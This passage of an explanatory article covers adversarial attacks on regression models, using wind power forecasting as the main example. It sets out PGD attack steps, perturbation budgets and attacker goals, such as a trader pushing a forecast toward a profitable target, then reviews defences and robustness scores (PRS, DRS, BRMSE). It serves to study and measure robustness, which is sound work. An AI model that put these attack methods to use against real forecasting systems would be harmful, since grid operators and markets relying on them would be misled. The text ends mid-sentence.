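# Measuring the adversarial robustness of regression models: accuracy loss and movement toward an attacker's goal

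## What does an attack on a regression model try to do?

A regression model predicts one or more continuous numbers, such as tomorrow's wind power, a steering angle or a driver's reaction time. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can cause serious errors in either kind of model. Adversarial robustness is how well a model's predictions withstand such changes. Most research on it has dealt with classifiers, especially image classifiers, and the resulting definitions must be adapted for regression.

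The running example is wind power forecasting. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) attacked two neural networks that predict wind power hour by hour for the next eight hours. The input, x, consists mainly of wind speed forecasts. The output is eight numbers, each a share of installed capacity, where 0 means no power and 1 means every turbine is at full output. The model is written f_θ, where θ stands for its trained parameters, and y is the power the turbines actually deliver. The clean prediction is ŷ = f_θ(x). An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, which changes the model's output to the attacked prediction ŷ_adv = f_θ(x + δ). The true value y stays the same because the attack changes only the input data.

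The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters only the inputs to a model that has already been trained. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, are a separate subject. The inputs are not always hard to reach. Weather data, for example, often come from public sources. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), which studies attacks on electricity demand forecasts, has the attacker alter the weather inputs because they are more vulnerable than the other features. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), the attacker intervenes earlier, corrupting the observations from which an AI weather model computes its forecast.

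### How much the attacker may change

An attacker who could rewrite the whole input could get almost any output, which would reveal little about the model. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such an unlimited attack on FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and pulled its 24-hour temperature forecast toward the conditions for hour 120. They concede that a meteorologist could easily spot the tampering. Most studies therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, and let the attacker choose any perturbation δ from S, the set that the budget allows.

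The size of δ is commonly measured with either the maximum norm or the Euclidean norm. The maximum norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value, so a limit of ε allows every value to change by up to ε at once. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under a limit of ε, a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

The toy linear model f(x) = 0.5 + 0.3x₁ − 0.4x₂ shows the difference. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the attacker can raise x₁ by 0.1 and lower x₂ by 0.1, which increases the prediction by 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.07. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the best move is to raise x₁ by 0.06 and lower x₂ by 0.08, which increases it by 0.1 × √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.05. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a linear model, the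 worst possible absolute error on a data point equals the clean absolute error plus ε times the size of the weights. That size is the sum of the absolute weights for a maximum-norm budget and their Euclidean length for a Euclidean one. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing the norm, especially when there are many inputs. If a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with weight 0.001, a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 can move its output by 1.0, the whole range from calm to full capacity, while a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can move it by only 0.01.

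The attack's budget also needs a justification. Heinrich and colleagues used the maximum norm with ε = 0.15 in standardised units, or about 0.5 metres per second of wind speed. They based this on the power curve of a common turbine, the Enercon E-115. Even where that curve is steepest, such a change in wind should not alter the output by more than 10% of rated power. As a rough guide, a forecast that changes by 40% of capacity under the same budget has responded far more strongly than the physics of a turbine would justify.

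In other applications, it is less safe to assume that a change within the budget leaves the true answer the same. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, attacked models that predict, among other things, house prices from features of the neighbourhood. If those features changed a little, the price might change too. They capped the change in each normalised feature at 0.1 and assumed that the true answer stays the same, while admitting that this is not strictly true.

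For time series, a single limit on how much the attacker may change the input can be too crude. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested large pretrained forecasting models under two limits. One capped the share of time steps the attacker could change, and the other capped the change at each step, scaled to the variance of the series. By default they attacked the last steps before the forecast begins, because they had found these the most vulnerable.

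### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker fully knows the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute how the output responds to each input value. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the predictions. NIST places a range of gray-box attackers in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

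An attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters can still attack it. In their black-box tests, Zhang and colleagues changed one input value at a time, recorded how the attack objective changed, and used these differences to estimate the gradient (the rates at which the objective changes with each input value). An attacker can also build a substitute model and compute perturbations on that. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate drowsiness and reaction time from recordings of brain activity. Perturbations they computed on a linear model also worked against a neural network, and vice versa.

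### Why success has no obvious definition

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, so its success rate is the share of attempts that change it. In regression, however, Nguyen and Raff point out that any change in the input should be expected to change the output somewhat, so a changed output alone doesn't show that an attack succeeded. A wind forecast that moves from 0.62 to 0.61, for example, has changed too little to matter to a grid operator. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, say that regression tasks have "no natural margins" and that the field has no formal definition of an attack on them.

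One solution is to choose a threshold for success. Meng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the output by at least t = 0.2. *DTP-Attack* (2026), which targets models that predict the paths of road users, also uses a preset threshold to turn a continuous quantity into a yes or no. The resulting success rate can show whether an attack does more than random noise. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, random noise of comparable size succeeded 0.00% of the time, while their deliberate attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time, so the amount of change alone did not cause the damage.

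But the experimenter chooses the threshold, and the success rate records only which side of it each prediction landed on. Meng and colleagues tested two attacks on a neural network that estimates drowsiness. One raised the mean output from 0.37 to 0.57 and had a success rate of 99.94%. The other raised it further, to 0.62, but had a lower success rate of 99.54%.

The alternative is to measure distance. Two standard measures for n predicted numbers are the root mean square error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE):

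$$\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y},y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}\qquad \mathrm{MAE}(\hat{y},y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i-y_i|$$

Suppose one four-hour forecast is off by 0.1 in every hour, and another is perfect for three hours and off by 0.4 in the fourth. Both have an MAE of 0.1, but their RMSEs are 0.1 and 0.2 because squaring gives the single large miss more weight. Heinrich and colleagues preferred RMSE for this reason, though their scores work with any non-negative error measure. Below, L is whichever measure the attacker optimises. The attacker must also choose a point to measure from or toward.

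### Three goals

Heinrich and colleagues distinguish three answers. In an **untargeted attack** the attacker wants the prediction to be as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

For wind power, this means pushing the forecast away from the real output, up or down, whichever increases the error fastest. The attacker does not control what the wrong forecast looks like, so it may be so implausible (full capacity on a still day, for example) that somebody notices and discards it.

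The formula also contains the true output y, which nobody knows yet when the model is forecasting tomorrow's value. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) distinguishes attackers who see the true output before they choose their perturbation from attackers who have only partial knowledge of how outputs depend on inputs. Zhang and colleagues used the clean prediction ŷ in place of y.

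In a **semi-targeted attack** the attacker still wants a large error but keeps the prediction within limits. Heinrich and colleagues allow for constraints of any form and then work with a lower bound a and an upper bound b for each predicted number, which together make up the constraint band:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_i\le f_\theta(x+\delta)_i\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

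For example, an attacker may want every hour of the forecast to lie between 0.5 and 0.75 of capacity, so that the forecast is wrong but believable. Meng and colleagues call their method a "target attack", but it is closer to this case because they require a minimum rise rather than a particular value.

In a **targeted attack** the attacker has chosen values, y_adv, and wants the prediction to come as close to them as possible:

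$$\min_{\delta\in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{adv}\big)$$

In a targeted attack, a trader might want the forecast to show wind power rising steadily through the afternoon, regardless of what the wind will do. An attack of this kind on a classifier succeeds only if the model outputs the chosen label. For a regression model, the attacker tries to reduce the distance between the forecast and the chosen target, which can shrink gradually and may never reach zero. The objective does not include the true value, so the attacker does not need to know it, and the attack does not have to make the forecast less accurate.

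The attacker, or the person running the test, chooses y_adv. Zhang and colleagues generated targets from the clean prediction by scaling it, flipping it, adding a steady drift or shifting a few selected hours. They reason that a plausible attacker would want a distortion that resembles a normal forecast and does harm slowly.

### Projected gradient descent

Researchers mostly solve these problems for neural networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which requires white-box access. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as the standard strong attack on image classifiers. An untargeted PGD attack with a maximum-norm budget runs as follows.

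1. Start from the unaltered input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the error L(f_θ(x), y) with respect to each input value.
3. Keep only the signs, and move every input value by a small step α in the direction that raises the error.
4. Wherever an input value has strayed more than ε from its original, set it back to the edge of the budget (this is the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new input.

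In symbols, with Clip for the fourth step,

$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big\}$$

The targeted version replaces y with y_adv and the plus sign with a minus, so that each step lowers the distance to the target.

In the toy model, the input x = (1, 0.5) gives a clean prediction of 0.60. Suppose the true value is 0.58, the budget ε is 0.1 and the step size α is 0.05. The prediction is already too high, so raising it increases the error. The first step moves the input to (1.05, 0.45) and the prediction to 0.635, and the second moves them to (1.10, 0.40) and 0.67. A third step would exceed the budget, so clipping undoes it. The error has grown from 0.02 to 0.09, and this increase of 0.07 is exactly what Ribeiro and colleagues' rule allows. If the attacker instead wants a prediction of 0.50, the steps go in the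 opposite direction and lower the prediction to 0.565 and then to 0.53, where the attack reaches the limit of its budget. It has moved the prediction by 0.07 of the 0.10 it needed.

The constraint band needs one more device, because the gradient of the error carries no information about the band. Heinrich and colleagues subtract a penalty from the quantity that the attack maximises:

$$L_\lambda = L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)-\lambda\,L_{[a,b]}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

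The term L_[a,b] measures how far the prediction lies outside the band and equals zero inside it. The weight λ was 1,000 throughout their work. In the toy model, suppose the band runs from 0.50 to 0.55 and both terms are squared distances. At the clean prediction of 0.60, the error term pushes the prediction up, away from the truth at 0.58. The penalty pushes it down about 2,500 times as hard, so the prediction falls to 0.565 and then to 0.53. Inside the band only the error term remains, and it pushes the prediction further down because the truth now lies above. With a larger budget, the prediction would have settled near the lower edge at 0.50. The limit is soft, so an attack can slightly overshoot the edge if that adds enough error.

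PGD finds the true worst case for a linear model, but for a neural network it finds a bad case without guaranteeing that no worse one exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and got tightly clustered final errors. This suggests that gradient-based methods will seldom do much better, though it does not rule out isolated worse points. Heinrich and colleagues took 100 steps of size 2ε/100, enough to cross the allowed range from one side to the other, after checking that doubling the number of steps did not make the attack more successful. They left out the random start because it made no significant difference in preliminary tests. However, if the clean prediction is used in place of the true value, the attack must start away from the clean input, because the squared error and its gradient are both zero there and the attack would never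 move.

### Training against attacks

The same machinery yields the best-known defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and fits it to the altered inputs, paired with their correct outputs:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the untargeted attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. Because the parameters change at every iteration, the developer has to compute fresh perturbations each time, which takes a lot of computation. NIST notes that the method also usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered data. Heinrich and colleagues trained only on altered inputs, all generated with untargeted PGD, including for the models they later tested against targeted and semi-targeted attacks.

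The reason robustness should reduce accuracy is easiest to see in linear models. For these models, the inner maximum has an exact formula, and Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training behaves much like familiar statistical methods that shrink a model's weights toward zero. Smaller weights limit how much an attacker can change the prediction, but they also make the model less responsive to real differences in the input. Beyond a certain attack budget, the optimal solution sets every weight to zero, so the model returns the same number for every input and no attack can change it.

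## How is loss of accuracy under attack measured, and what does it miss?

Robustness measures usually start from accuracy, meaning how far the predictions are from the true values after an attacker has altered the inputs. They start there because a model that always predicts the same value is immune to attack but useless for forecasting.

### Error, rise and ratio

The simplest measure is the error on attacked inputs. The tester attacks every example in a test set, runs the model on the altered inputs and computes RMSE(ŷ_adv, y). Yu and colleagues used this measure to compare six training methods on six datasets under two attacks, a five-step PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step as large as the budget allows. On California house prices, their own method had the lowest RMSE under FGSM, 0.635 against 0.641 for the runner-up. Under PGD, which had a larger budget,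 the runner-up did better, with 0.732 against 0.755. A ranking by attacked error can change with the attack and its budget.

The error under attack also includes the error the model already had. Subtracting the clean error leaves the absolute rise, RMSE(ŷ_adv, y) − RMSE(ŷ, y). Heinrich and colleagues attacked two networks, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) for single wind farms and a convolutional neural network (CNN) that forecasts for the whole of Germany from weather maps. Untargeted PGD raised the LSTM's mean RMSE from 12.90% of installed capacity to 15.30%, a rise of 2.40 percentage points, and the CNN's from 5.24% to 46.18%, a rise of almost 41 points.

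The absolute rise in error is in the output's unit, so a rise in megawatts cannot be compared with a rise in degrees of steering angle. Dividing by the clean error removes the unit. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), which tests classifiers that detect fraudulent text messages, gives another reason to divide. Two models can have the same score under attack even though one has barely declined and the other has fallen sharply from a much better score. Similarly, if two regression models both have an error of 6 under attack but had clean errors of 5 and 2, their ratios of attacked to clean error are 1.2 and 3.

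But the less accurate model can also have the better ratio. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested several defences for neural networks that predict the quality score of a wine. In NN50, a second neural network alters half of the training inputs. In onPure, the model estimates which clean inputs could have produced the possibly altered input it receives, and averages its predictions over them. Under the PGD attack, NN50's RMSE rose from 0.79 to 0.90, while onPure's stayed at 1.11. The ratio makes onPure look perfectly robust, yet NN50 is more accurate both with and without the attack. In the extreme case, a model that always returns the same number has a ratio of exactly 1, however inaccurate it is.

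Adversarial training can make a model look more robust than it is in the same way. For Heinrich and colleagues' LSTM, it lowered the error under attack from 15.30% to 14.99% but raised the clean error from 12.90% to 13.24%. The gap between the clean and attacked errors shrank by 0.65 percentage points, but more than half of that came from the clean forecasts getting worse. A ratio or a rise in error is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the clean and attacked errors.

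### The Performance Robustness Score

The error ratio has no upper limit. To get a score between 0 and 1, Heinrich and colleagues begin with the ratio

$$q=\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y}_{adv},y)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y},y)+\gamma}$$

where γ is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁰, that prevents division by zero. Leaving γ aside, q − 1 is the relative rise in error: 0 if the attack changes nothing, 1 if it doubles the error. The exponential of minus that rise, exp(1 − q), starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as the error grows. If the attack happens to make the prediction more accurate, q is below 1 and the exponential exceeds 1, so they cap it. The result is the Performance Robustness Score (PRS):

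$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y}_{adv},y)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y},y)+\gamma}\right),\,1\right)$$

| Attacked error ÷ clean error | Relative rise in error | PRS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 400% | 0.02 |

Each time the attacked error rises by an amount equal to the clean error, the PRS falls to about 37% of its previous value. The score therefore changes noticeably with moderate damage but barely differs between severe cases. In Arce and colleagues' wine experiment, PGD raised RMSE to about 20 times its clean value for the undefended model and about 8.5 times for the model with standard adversarial training. Both PRS values round to 0.00, although the training more than halved the RMSE under attack, from 15.19 to 6.46.

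The exponential is a convention. The fraction 1/q would also fall from 1 toward 0, giving 0.50 and 0.20 for ratios of 2 and 5. A PRS of 0.37 therefore doesn't mean that 37% of the accuracy remains. The score also depends on the error measure. If mean squared error replaces RMSE, a doubled RMSE counts as a quadrupled error, and the PRS falls from 0.37 to 0.05.

Because the PRS divides by the clean prediction's error, it can mislead when that prediction is almost exactly right. If an attack raises a forecast's error from 0.1% of capacity to 0.5%, the PRS is 0.02, though a grid operator would hardly care about the change. A forecast whose error rises from 20% to 30% scores 0.61. If the clean prediction is perfect, only γ remains in the denominator, and any visible change produces a score of 0.

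### The worst input within reach

All the figures so far depend on the attack that the tester happened to run. Statistical theory instead uses the worst input within the attacker's reach. The adversarial L₂ risk of a fitted model f̂ is

$$R_r(\hat f,f^*)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{X'\in B(X,r)}\big[\hat f(X')-f^*(X)\big]^2$$

Here f*(X) is the average true output for input X, and B(X, r) is the set of permitted inputs within distance r of X, where r is the perturbation budget. The term "sup" denotes the largest squared error over that set. The expectation 𝔼 averages over new inputs and over the random training sample. When r = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary squared error against f*.

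Even a perfect model has a positive risk under this definition. If the true relationship is f*(x) = 2x and the model has learned it exactly, an attacker with r = 0.1 can still shift the prediction by 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.04. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* shows how this limits every method. For n training examples, d input variables and a true function of smoothness β, the best achievable risk, in the worst case over such functions, is of the order

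$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

More data shrinks only the second term. The first comes from the attacker, and it stays however much data the developer collects.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, used this risk to study models that fit their training data almost exactly, as large neural networks often do. They call a model δ-interpolating if its predictions on the training data are all within δ of the training outputs. Without an attacker, some models that pass through every noisy training point still learn at the best possible rate. These models follow a smooth, accurate curve except in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points, where they jump to the training outputs. A new input seldom lands in one of these neighbourhoods by chance, but an attacker can move it into one.

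The core of the proof is short. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, so that each training output is pure noise, ξᵢ. A δ-interpolating model must predict a value within δ of ξᵢ at the training input Xᵢ. An attacker who can move a new input onto Xᵢ therefore causes an error of at least |ξᵢ| − δ. If the noise at that point was 1.5 and δ is 0.3, the error is at least 1.2, whatever the model's architecture. Taking the worst training point within reach and averaging over inputs adds a third term to the risk:

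$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,X_i\in B(x,r)}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Peng and Yang prove that this lower bound holds for every δ-interpolating model, and they construct models that match it up to a constant factor.

How much the extra term matters depends on δ and on nrᵈ, which is roughly proportional to the number of training points within the attacker's reach. If the fit is loose enough that δ exceeds a certain multiple of √(log n), the extra term is negligible. If the model fits to within a fixed multiple of the noise level and nrᵈ does not shrink toward zero, the risk does not converge to zero. Once nrᵈ exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk of such a model grows in proportion to log(nrᵈ), and the model eventually does worse than one that always predicts zero. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size", since with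 r fixed, more data puts more noisy points within the attacker's reach.

In one simulation with r = 0.1, when the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples, the adversarial loss of an ordinary smooth estimator fell from 0.191 to 0.121, but the loss of a version that interpolates the training data exactly rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

They also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower, using 100 random splits of the data into 300 training cars and 92 test cars. The true function f* is unknown for real cars, so they measured error against the recorded values. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, the median squared error on clean test inputs rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. With r = 0.1, the error under attack rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The later figures are imprecise, but the direction fits the theory, and a developer who watched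 only the clean test error would have seen little of the damage. The theorems concern rates of growth and the hardest true functions, so they don't predict the error under attack for any particular network.

### Truth or clean prediction?

Each of these measures is a distance from a reference point. Error is the distance from the true value, and instability is the distance from the clean prediction, or how far the attack moved the output. A tester can compute instability as soon as the model has run, but can compute error only once the true value is known.

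Researchers sometimes define robustness with one reference point and report results with the other. Yu and colleagues define a robust model as one whose outputs for two neighbouring inputs differ by no more than a set amount, which is a limit on instability. In their experiments, however, they search for the input that maximises the error against the true value, and report RMSE against that value.

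In the worst case the two quantities are closely linked. Let E be the average squared error of the clean prediction against f*, and I the average of the largest squared movement that an attacker can cause. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* proves that

$$\tfrac{1}{5}(E+I)\;\le\;R_r\;\le\;2(E+I)$$

Suppose a clean prediction lies 4 above the truth and an attacker can move it by up to 3 in either direction. The worst squared error is (4 + 3)² = 49. The squared clean error and the squared shift add up to 16 + 9 = 25, so the bounds are 5 and 50. A model can therefore have a low worst-case error only if it is accurate on clean inputs and stable under attack. This link holds for the worst attack within the budget, but an attacker with a different goal may choose a different attack.

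Error under attack can be measured against two different values. The adversarial L₂ risk uses f*(X), the average outcome for input X, while a test on real data uses the recorded outcome y, which also contains random fluctuation. In wind power, for example, y includes the effect of gusts that no forecast could predict. An attacker who knew about a gust in advance could use that knowledge to push the forecast farther from y. By the paper's bound, measuring against y instead of f* increases the worst average absolute error by at most the average size of the fluctuation.

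### Forecasts that carry probabilities

Some models predict a whole probability distribution, for example a most likely output of 50 megawatts and a 90% chance of a value between 40 and 60. An attack can corrupt the stated uncertainty as well as the central value. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so over many forecasts, the 90% ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

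RMSE depends only on the central values. Testers therefore add the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\ln\!\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A lower NLL is better. For the same error of 1 in the predicted mean, the NLL changes with σ. It is 1.42 for σ = 1, 11.81 for σ = 0.2 because the forecast is overconfident, and 3.23 for σ = 10 because the forecast is needlessly vague.

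In their defence experiments, Arce and colleagues reported both measures for the wine scores and for a second task, Energy, which involves predicting the heating load of buildings. The attacks had a Euclidean budget of 2. The figures below show each value before and after PGD. OffPure is a variant of onPure that weights all sampled versions of the model equally, whereas onPure gives more weight to those that better explain the input it received.

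| Model | Wine RMSE | Wine NLL | Energy RMSE | Energy NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.75 → 15.19 | 1.16 → 149.05 | 2.32 → 8.55 | 0.64 → 160.89 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 → 6.46 | 1.15 → 22.88 | 2.41 → 6.26 | 1.33 → 13.09 |
| NN50 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 1.22 → 1.34 | 2.25 → 3.71 | 1.75 → 3.48 |
| onPure | 1.11 → 1.11 | 1.25 → 1.35 | 2.96 → 3.19 | 6.09 → 7.23 |
| offPure | 1.13 → 1.15 | 6.69 → 7.04 | 2.85 → 2.98 | 30.52 → 36.11 |

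On Energy, the undefended model's error grew less than fourfold, but its NLL rose from 0.64 to about 161 because its forecasts became wrong without becoming correspondingly uncertain. OffPure's RMSE is close to onPure's on both tasks, but its NLL is about five times as high, even on clean inputs, so the defence itself harmed calibration. With RMSE alone, the two defences would have looked about equal. A PRS-style ratio would not work for NLL, because NLL can be zero or negative.

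The wine scores in this dataset run from 3 to 8, so an error of 15 is three times the width of the scale, and anyone who read such a prediction would know that something had gone wrong. In an earlier study, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) considered an attacker with a more specific aim, a winery that slightly misreports its laboratory measurements so that a rating agency's model will overrate its wine. With a budget of 0.7, the attack raised the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. In another experiment, the attacker tried to quadruple the predictive variance without changing the mean prediction, which would leave the RMSE unchanged if the attack succeeded completely.

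### Three attacks on one forecast

Even when a model predicts only single values, its error can fail to register a successful attack. Suppose a model forecasts wind power for two consecutive hours, and the true output is 50 megawatts in each, written (50, 50). The clean prediction is (54, 46), a falling forecast. A trader would profit if the market expected rising wind and wants the forecast to read (46, 54). The clean prediction has an RMSE of 4 against the truth and lies 8 from the trader's target. Three attacks produce these results:

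| Prediction | Values | Distance from truth (error) | Distance from clean prediction | Distance from target | PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (54, 46) | 4 | 0 | 8 | – |
| Attack A | (46, 54) | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Attack B | (70, 30) | 20 | 16 | 24 | 0.02 |
| Attack C | (50, 50) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

Attack A gives the trader exactly the forecast he wanted. Each hour's forecast is off by as much as before, but in the opposite direction. The error is therefore still 4, so the absolute rise is 0, the ratio is 1 and the PRS is perfect. Yet anyone who buys or sells according to whether the wind is rising or falling will now make the opposite choice.

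Attack B multiplies the error by five, which makes it the worst of the three for a grid operator who has to balance supply and demand. It is still a failure for the trader, because it exaggerates the fall he wanted to hide and triples the distance to his target. A measure based only on the target would therefore count the model as robust. Heinrich and colleagues argue that such a model is not robust, because an attack that misses its target can still do the victim serious harm.

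Attack C makes the forecast perfect because the true output happens to lie halfway between the clean prediction and the target. The grid operator is better off than without the attack, but the attacker has still moved the forecast halfway to the target. If the true output had been (54, 46), the same shift would have raised the error from 0 to 4.

Instability would detect Attack A, since the prediction moved by 8, but it would not show that the attacker got what he wanted. A prediction of (62, 38) is also 8 from the clean prediction, but its error is 12 and it is 16 from the target.

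The clean error limits how far an attack can move a prediction without making it less accurate. If the clean and attacked predictions are each within e of the truth, they can be at most 2e apart. Attack A reaches this limit, since it moves the prediction by 8 and the clean error is 4. Heinrich and colleagues' LSTM has an average clean error of 12.9% of capacity, and an attack could move a wind forecast with that error by up to 25.8 points without making it less accurate. At the CNN's average of 5.24%, the limit is about 10.5 points. Attacks can therefore move the predictions of less accurate models further without increasing their error.

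A perfect clean prediction would leave no such room, but the rise in error would still not show whether the attacker succeeded. If the truth and the clean prediction were both (50, 50), the attacked predictions (46, 54) and (54, 46) would each have an error of 4, but one would hit the trader's target exactly and the other would miss it by 8. For targeted and semi-targeted attacks, Heinrich and colleagues therefore add the Deformation Robustness Score (DRS), which measures movement toward the target or band, and combine it with the PRS.

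For untargeted attacks they use the PRS alone, because the attacker's objective is the error itself and there is no target or band to measure from. This suits a saboteur who wants the grid operator to pay for as much imbalance as possible, in either direction. The error measure must still match the harm. RMSE treats a shortage and a surplus of the same size equally, even if the shortage costs the operator more. If someone could profit from one particular wrong forecast, as the trader could, the threat is no longer purely untargeted, and a stable error is weak evidence that the model is safe.

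## How is movement toward the attacker's goal measured and combined with accuracy loss?

A trader who wants the wind forecast to be (46, 54) judges an attack by how close the forecast comes to those values, whatever the actual wind output is. Heinrich and colleagues base the DRS on that distance, then combine the DRS with the PRS into the Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS).

### Distance to a target

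For a targeted attack, the DRS compares two distances to the target y_adv, one from the clean prediction and one from the attacked prediction:

$$\mathrm{DRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y},y_{adv})}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y}_{adv},y_{adv})+\gamma}\right),\,1\right)$$

The DRS does not use the true value y, so a tester can compute it before anyone knows how much power the turbines will deliver. Its fraction has the clean distance to the target in the numerator and the attacked distance in the denominator, because a successful targeted attack shrinks this distance. The PRS has the attacked error in the numerator, because a harmful attack increases the error. In both scores, a worse result for the victim makes the fraction larger and therefore the exponential smaller.

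If the attack changes nothing, the fraction is 1 and the DRS is exp(0) = 1. If the attack halves the distance, the fraction is 2 and the DRS is exp(−1), or 0.37. If it hits the target exactly, only the tiny constant γ remains in the denominator, so the fraction becomes enormous and the DRS is 0.

The cap of 1 applies to attacks that move the prediction away from the target. Attack B from the earlier example tripled the prediction's distance from the trader's target, from 8 to 24 megawatts, which gives exp(1 − 8/24) = 1.95 before the cap and 1 after it. A DRS of 1 therefore means only that the prediction came no closer to the target. It may have stayed the same or moved a long way in another direction.

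| Share of the distance that remains | Clean ÷ attacked distance | DRS |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.00 |

The DRS falls fastest around the halfway point and hardly changes near the target. In the toy linear model, the attack that aimed for 0.50 but moved the prediction only from 0.60 to 0.53 already has a DRS of 0.10. That score may be fair for a trader who only needs the forecast to look roughly right, but it would be too harsh on the model for someone who needs an exact value.

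Like the PRS, the DRS depends on the error measure. An attack that halves the distance has a DRS of 0.37 with RMSE but 0.05 with mean squared error.

### Distance to a band

In a semi-targeted attack, the constraint band from a to b takes the place of the target. To measure how far a prediction is from this band, Heinrich and colleagues define the bounded root mean square error (BRMSE):

$$\mathrm{BRMSE}_{[a,b]}(\hat{y})=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\chi_{\{\hat{y}_i<a_i\}}(\hat{y}_i-a_i)^2+\chi_{\{b_i<\hat{y}_i\}}(\hat{y}_i-b_i)^2\Big)}$$

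The symbol χ is 1 if the condition in its subscript holds and 0 if it does not. A predicted hour inside the band therefore contributes nothing, and an hour outside contributes its squared distance to the nearer edge. A target is the special case of a band with no width: if a and b both equal y_adv, the BRMSE is the ordinary RMSE to the target. The band version of the DRS has the same form as the target version:

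$$\mathrm{DRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{BRMSE}_{[a,b]}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{BRMSE}_{[a,b]}(\hat{y}_{adv})+\gamma}\right),\,1\right)$$

Suppose the true output is again (50, 50) and the clean prediction is (54, 46), but the attacker now wants the predictions for both hours to lie between 40 and 48 megawatts. The second is already in that range and the first is 6 megawatts above it, so the BRMSE is √(36/2) = 4.24. An attack changes the prediction to (50, 46). The first hour is now only 2 megawatts above the range, and the BRMSE falls to √(4/2) = 1.41. The fraction is 3 and the DRS is exp(−2), or about 0.14.

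Meanwhile the forecast has become more accurate: its RMSE against the truth fell from 4 to 2.83, so the PRS is 1. The low DRS correctly reflects that the prediction moved most of the way to the band, but a semi-targeted attacker by definition wants the largest possible error inside the band, and here the error shrank. The band DRS measures only movement toward the band, while the PRS measures the loss of accuracy, so a semi-targeted attack has fully succeeded only when both scores are low. In a targeted attack, the PRS measures harm to the victim that the attacker may not care about.

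### One total from two scores

Heinrich and colleagues argue that, from the victim's point of view, a model is robust only if both scores are high. They combine them as follows:

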